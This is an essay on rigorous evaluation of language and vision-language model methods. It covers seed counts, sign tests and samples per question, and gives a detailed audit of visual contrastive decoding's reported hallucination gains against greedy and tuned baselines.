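The paper recommends at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME 2024, but ten is a low minimum. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.7% on that test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. An average of ten runs therefore has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a 95% margin of about 4.2 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 44 seeds for each average. Three OpenRS models, which were trained from this one, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. When the paper retested them, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and their differences from the original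 model's score are well within the noise.

Using greedy decoding does not remove the noise. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 6.3 points between sampled runs and 9.2 points between greedy runs on different set-ups in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

With so few questions, the evaluator should also use the exact sign test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Suppose a method beats greedy decoding on five AIME problems and loses on none, a gain of 16.7 points. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, so even this gain isn't significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact test whenever there are fewer than 25 disagreements. Ordinary intervals for a single score are also too narrow on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and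 Ivanova (2025) ran simulations and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes.

### How many samples per question

A single greedy run scores an answer the same whether the model barely preferred it or gave it nearly all the probability. It also doesn't show how much of the noise the evaluator could have removed. In Miller's example of true/false questions, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One sampled answer then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random draw. Averaging many sampled answers to each question would remove the part from the random draw, which is two thirds of the total. Greedy decoding turns every probability into 0 or 1, so the variance is still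 1/4, but all of it comes from differences between questions and repeating the run would remove none of it.

With K sampled answers per question on each side, the smallest detectable effect in this example is

2.8 × √((1/12 + 1/(3K)) / N)

if the two systems' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller uses 1/9 in place of 1/12, but the stated correlation gives 1/12.)

| Answers per question, each side | 500 questions | 30 questions |
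|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 points | 33 points |
| 4 | 5.1 | 21 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 17 |
| 64 | 3.7 | 15 |

A method that only changes the decoding will often correlate more strongly with its baseline, which lowers these limits and makes extra samples more useful. Wang found that on MATH500 the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the noise from sampling the answers. Drawing 16 samples per question cuts the sampling noise to a quarter of its level with one sample. For a test of that size, 4 samples per question are a reasonable minimum and 16 are usually enough. On a 30-problem test, 64 samples per problem give a precise score for those problems, but testing whether the gain holds elsewhere requires more problems.

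Extra baseline samples can't remove the noise from running the method only once. With 16 baseline answers and one method answer per question, the detection limit on 500 questions is 6.4 points. The evaluator should average each question's answers before testing, because 16 answers to each of 500 questions still give 500 independent observations. For one-word answers, the evaluator can use the model's probabilities instead of samples.

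### The minimum to report

- **The paired interval.** Give the gain with its 95% interval, and the wins and losses if each system gave one answer per question.
- **The seeds.** State how many runs each side had and how much their scores varied. For greedy runs, give the engine, GPU, number format and batch size instead, with the result of a repeat run.
- **The number of questions.** Include the number of photographs or passages if several questions share one, and the smallest effect the test could detect.
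- **The number of comparisons.** Count every method, model, test and setting that the evaluator tried, including those left out of the paper, and correct the significance threshold for that number.

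## A full comparison protocol applied to one published claim

The original paper on visual contrastive decoding (VCD), by Leng and colleagues, is a good subject for a full audit because its tables are detailed, its appendix compares several decoders, and other groups have since rerun many of its tests.

### What the paper claimed

Leng and colleagues concluded that VCD significantly reduces object hallucination without further training, and reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE and up to 18% on MME. F1 combines precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model finds). The baseline in their main tables, labeled "Regular", is plain sampling, and the VCD scores also come from sampling.

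The table gives POPE accuracy without VCD, then with it, averaged over five runs. A-OKVQA is another source of images.

| Images and setting | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.3 → 87.7 | 80.7 → 84.5 | 84.7 → 88.6 |
| COCO, popular | 81.9 → 85.4 | 78.2 → 81.5 | 84.1 → 87.1 |
| COCO, adversarial | 79.0 → 80.9 | 75.8 → 79.6 | 82.3 → 84.3 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 83.5 → 86.2 | 80.9 → 84.1 | 86.7 → 89.2 |
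| A-OKVQA, popular | 79.9 → 81.9 | 76.2 → 79.8 | 85.6 → 87.9 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.0 → 75.0 | 70.7 → 74.3 | 79.6 → 81.3 |
| GQA, random | 83.7 → 86.7 | 79.7 → 83.7 | 81.0 → 85.6 |
| GQA, popular | 78.2 → 80.7 | 73.9 → 78.6 | 76.0 → 81.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 75.1 | 75.5 → 80.0 |

VCD had higher accuracy in all 27 comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The 7.4-point gain in F1 is for Qwen-VL on GQA's popular setting, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points. F1 tends to be higher for a system that answers "Yes" more often. On a balanced test, always answering "Yes" gives an F1 of 66.7% and always answering "No" gives zero, although both are right half the time.

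The 18% is for InstructBLIP on MME's perception questions. The same gain was 6.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.8% for Qwen-VL. (InstructBLIP's ten task scores don't add up to the printed totals, but their sums give nearly the same percentage.)

### The decoder

The appendix repeats one of the 27 comparisons, LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random setting, with five other decoders. These are the accuracies, with the result from the main table added:

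| Decoder | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 50), temperature 1.5 | 79.28 | 86.97 | +7.69 |
| Top-k (k = 50) | 83.04 | 87.49 | +4.45 |
| Plain sampling | 83.29 | 87.73 | +4.44 |
| Top-p (p = 0.9) | 84.91 | 87.82 | +2.91 |
| Top-k (k = 50), temperature 0.7 | 85.17 | 87.94 | +2.77 |
| Greedy | 87.10 | 88.49 | +1.39 |

VCD's accuracy varies by 1.5 points across these decoders, while the baseline's varies by 7.8, so the size of the gain depends mostly on the baseline.

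Leng and colleagues took the table as evidence that VCD helps with any decoder. That is true for this model and setting, but they didn't report greedy results for the other models, the other POPE settings or MME. Yin and colleagues later ran all nine POPE settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. VCD lowered accuracy in seven of them, and by an average of 1.5 points across all nine. Its best result was on COCO's random setting, the one in the appendix. But on Qwen-VL, VCD beat greedy decoding in all three COCO settings.

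Similar evidence appeared within months of the original paper. *Pensieve* (2024), which proposes a competing method, compared VCD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, and VCD scored lower in five of the six popular and adversarial comparisons. For InstructBLIP on COCO, the greedy accuracies in *Pensieve* are about 3 points higher than the VCD accuracies in the original paper, though the two set-ups may differ.

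Other papers reused the sampling baseline. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) copied the "Regular" and VCD rows and reported 90.2% for its own method on COCO's random setting, a gain of 6.9 points over the copied baseline. Against the greedy score from the same source, the gain would have been 3.1 points. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) also reprints these rows, but warns readers not to treat the baseline as greedy.

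### Tuning and the method's parts

In the main tables, VCD and the baseline each have one set of decoder settings. But Leng and colleagues also tried 12 versions of VCD on MME. They used 999 steps of image noise for POPE and 500 for MME without explaining the difference. There is little sign that they picked the settings most favorable to VCD, since it scored much higher on MME with a stricter plausibility constraint than the one they used.

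The untuned baseline is the bigger problem. If each side uses its best decoder from the table above, the gain on that setting is 1.39 points instead of 4.44.

The original paper tested VCD without the constraint, but not the constraint without VCD's subtraction. Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues ran that control later and found that the constraint explains much of the gain over sampling. An experiment in the original appendix came close to showing this. When Leng and colleagues reduced the contrast strength α from 1 to 0.25, LLaVA-1.5 kept about 70% of its gain on MME's perception questions (43 of 62 points). They interpreted this as stability. Setting α to 0 while leaving the constraint on would have tested the constraint alone. (MME scores varied a lot between runs, so the 70% is only approximate.)

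### The answer prior and altered inputs

The POPE tables give precision and recall but no yes rate. On a balanced test, readers can still recover the false-positive rate:

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

In the original paper's appendix, greedy decoding has a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 76.3%, so its FPR is 2.1%. Greedy VCD has a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 84.6%, so its FPR is 7.6%. The discrimination measure d′ falls from 2.75 to 2.45, by almost the same amount as in the data from Yin and colleagues. The appendix therefore already contained evidence that VCD's gain over greedy decoding came from a greater tendency to answer "Yes".

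With InstructBLIP, by contrast, VCD cut the FPR on COCO's random setting from 17.8% to 10.3% and left recall at about 79%, which a threshold shift can't do. But the baseline was plain sampling, and sampling less randomly can also reduce false positives. From the greedy decoding scores in *Pensieve*, the same model's FPR works out to 4.4% and its recall to 80.3%, both better than with VCD.

Leng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the photographs and found that LLaVA-1.5's POPE score fell, using only regular decoding. A full test of altered inputs also needs VCD runs on the noisy photographs, which Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues did not do either. VCD might help less on noisy photographs, because the normal run and the weakened run would be more alike.

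POPE allows a limited check of robustness, with its random questions as the clean inputs and its adversarial questions as the altered inputs. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, accuracy falls from random to adversarial questions by 4.3 points with sampling and 6.9 with VCD, a robustness gain of −2.5 points. The gain is −1.9 for Qwen-VL and −0.1 for InstructBLIP. With greedy decoding, the scores from Yin and colleagues give −3.2 for LLaVA-1.5. VCD therefore seems to make LLaVA-1.5 more sensitive to plausible but absent objects.

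### Models, scoring, compute and noise

The models in the original paper date from 2023, and newer ones leave less room for improvement on POPE. In *SAVAA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.2% on POPE's random setting with plain decoding and about the same with that paper's own method. Across three newer models and four methods, plain decoding scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons on this setting. VCD wasn't one of the four methods, so its gain on these models could differ.

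Scoring can also change a POPE result considerably. Jayakumar and Thilak listed the gains that six papers reported for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the adversarial setting, baseline F1 ranged from 73.5 to 82.1, and the paper with the lowest baseline reported the largest gain, 10.8 points. In Jayakumar and Thilak's own run, reading the answer from the wrong tokens changed F1 by 6.1 points, more than the gain in five of the six papers.

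Leng and colleagues also used GPT-4V to score open-ended descriptions of 24 images. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score from 3.23 to 4.15 out of 10, but they used only one judge and gave no error bars. They gave GPT-4V both descriptions together, with VCD's first in the published example, so the scores may partly reflect the order.

The original paper describes VCD's computational overhead as minimal, but it compares VCD with methods that need training or extra models. *YARD* (2026) measured 5.1 seconds for VCD and 2.6 seconds for plain decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It also found that VCD reduced the share of invented objects from 10.5% to 8.3%, which conflicts with the caption results of Yin et al. and Bendre et al. A different baseline decoder may explain some of the conflict.

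The baseline gets only one run in each of these comparisons. Voting adds little on one-word answers, so a fair way to use a second run on POPE would be to ask each question in two wordings and average the log-odds.

The original paper reports averages and standard deviations over five runs, which is more than many papers do to account for noise. On POPE, most of the gains over sampling are well outside the variation between runs. MME is noisier. With the same VCD settings, LLaVA-1.5 has a perception score of 1364.0 in one table and 1340.9 in another.

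The 1.39-point gain over greedy decoding is harder to judge without the counts of wins and losses. On 3,000 questions, it means about 42 more wins than losses, which is significant by the sign test only if the two systems disagreed on no more than about 460 questions. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the test assumes because POPE asks several questions about each photograph.

These checks leave a much narrower claim. With greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO's random questions by about 1.4 points, largely by making the model answer "Yes" more often. VCD also took about twice as long.

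### What the existing checklists omit

Yin and colleagues propose three criteria for judging a method that claims to reduce hallucination. Evaluators should account for the decoder, check whether the method changes answers in only one direction, and count the correct answers that it spoils. Sun lists seven requirements for work on truthfulness:

1. Report how much the training data overlaps with the test.
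2. Use judges from more than one model family.
3. Try at least two judging prompts on the same answers.
4. Beat a sweep of temperature and top-p.
5. Report answers of similar length, and answers that aren't refusals, separately.
6. Give paired bootstrap intervals.
7. Run at least three seeds.

In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues called for comparing each method with greedy decoding and with structureless controls, such as random noise or a constant in place of its adjustment.

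| Check | Three criteria | Seven requirements | Greedy and structureless controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning | No | Yes | No |
| Parts | No | No | Partly |
| Answer prior | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Altered inputs | No | No | No |
| Model and scoring | No | Mostly | No |
| Compute | No | No | No |
| Noise | Partly | Yes | No |

All three lists leave out compute and altered inputs. The criterion about one-directional changes is also too strict if evaluators treat it as a pass-or-fail test. A method that removed only false "Yes" answers would change answers in one direction and still be a real improvement. Comparing hits and false alarms with the baseline's threshold curve avoids this problem.

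Sun's list doesn't include a test of a method's parts, although Sun ran a useful one. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, the model scored 73.5% both when it criticised its answer before revising it and when it rewrote the answer without criticising it, so the written criticism apparently added nothing. The requirement about length and refusals was also useful, because the trained adapter's one-point gain halved on answers of similar length and became a 2.2-point loss when Sun excluded refusals.

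### The combined protocol

In this table, a run means answering the whole test once. A VCD run costs about as much as two baseline runs.

| Check | Baseline or control to run | Warning sign | Approximate extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Greedy decoding and the developer's sampling settings, each with and without the method | The gain changes sign or shrinks by more than half | One baseline run and one method run |
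| Tuning | The best of 20 settings for each side, chosen on 200 separate questions | Most of the gain disappears when both sides use their best setting | 4,000 answers per side |
| Parts | The method without its main mechanism, then with random noise in its place | Either control matches the full method | Two runs |
| Answer prior | Greedy decoding with a tuned threshold; rotated options for multiple choice | Hits and false alarms rise together | Almost none with saved probabilities; one run per side for each extra rotation |
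| Altered inputs | The same decoders on each altered set | The fall shrinks only because the clean score is lower | One baseline run and one method run per set and decoder |
| Model and scoring | A newer model from another family; a second prompt, and a second judge if a model marks the answers | The gain appears only with the weakest baseline or one judge | At least double the main comparison |
| Compute | A majority vote or another use of the same budget | The baseline does as well for the same money | Up to 16 samples per question |
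| Noise | A second baseline run with another batch size; a count of wins and losses | The 95% interval includes zero, or the two baseline runs differ by as much as the gain | One baseline run |

For long reasoning, the developer's recommended sampling settings should replace greedy decoding as the main baseline.

### The cost for small groups

The full protocol is a lot of work, but it may not require a large laboratory, since two of the studies behind it were done with modest resources. Sun, an independent researcher, ran more than 120 experiments alone. Bendre and colleagues used a single L4 graphics card, though limited computing power forced them to restrict their layer-by-layer analysis to one model and one benchmark.

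Yes/no tests take especially little compute. An evaluator can save the logits of "Yes" and "No" from VCD's normal and weakened runs, then calculate the expected results for greedy decoding, sampling at any temperature, the constraint alone, and any α, β or threshold. At the speed Huo and colleagues measured for VCD, collecting the logits for one POPE test takes about 15 minutes.

For other tasks, the minimum is:

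- the main baseline for that kind of task, with and without the method;
- the method's own decoder without the mechanism that supposedly produces the gain;
- a majority vote at equal cost, if the method draws or revises several answers;
- the wins and losses between the method and the main baseline, where each answer is right or wrong.

Authors who can't run the remaining checks can narrow their claim instead. A result from one model is still useful if the abstract names the model, and a paper that makes no claim about robustness can leave out tests on altered inputs.

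### Methods that help only in some settings

Another objection is that strict baselines may lead researchers to reject methods that would be useful elsewhere. This is a reasonable concern, because someone who dismissed all contrastive decoding over VCD's results would overlook AvisC's gains. In tests by Chen and colleagues, AvisC raised InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 47.2% to 71.3% on questions with one correct option, while VCD lowered it to 41.2%. On questions with several correct options, AvisC raised the 13B version's accuracy from 52.5% to 89.5%, while VCD left it unchanged.

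These results came from sampling, and skipping the greedy baseline would leave it unclear whether this promising method helps. It is better to report the gain for each setting, so readers can find the one they use, than to give the method a single pass or fail. At temperature 1.5, for instance, VCD added 7.7 points. Few people would answer yes/no questions at that temperature, but a similar gain in story writing could matter to those who need varied text.

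### What papers reported in 2026

Some recent papers follow parts of this protocol. *DoubtLess*, which uses contrastive decoding to shorten a model's reasoning, compares its method with a simple alternative, a prompt that asks for concise reasoning. Plain decoding took 156.2 seconds per problem, the concise prompt 137.5 and the method 119.4, so the method saved 24% of the time against plain decoding but 13% against the prompt. Applying the same adjustments to random tokens changed the length of the reasoning by only 1%, compared with 31% for the method. The random-token result is good evidence for the mechanism, although the timings cover just 14 problems.

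*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a steering method with greedy decoding and reports that the method adds about 2% to the time per token. Its most useful comparison is with a control that intervenes equally often. The share of captions with invented objects was 1.5 percentage points lower with the full method than with this control, but the paper gives no confidence intervals and says the difference may not be stable.

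Papers still sometimes report greedy results only in an appendix. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) does this for one model, LLaVA-1.5, much as the original VCD paper did, but covers all three POPE settings and captions. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes greedy decoding in its main caption table, with error bars. For LLaVA-1.5, 20.4% (±2.8 points) of greedy captions contained an invented object.

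These examples are too few to show how common such reporting has become. None of the comparisons described here includes a search for the baseline's best temperature, which would add little compute.
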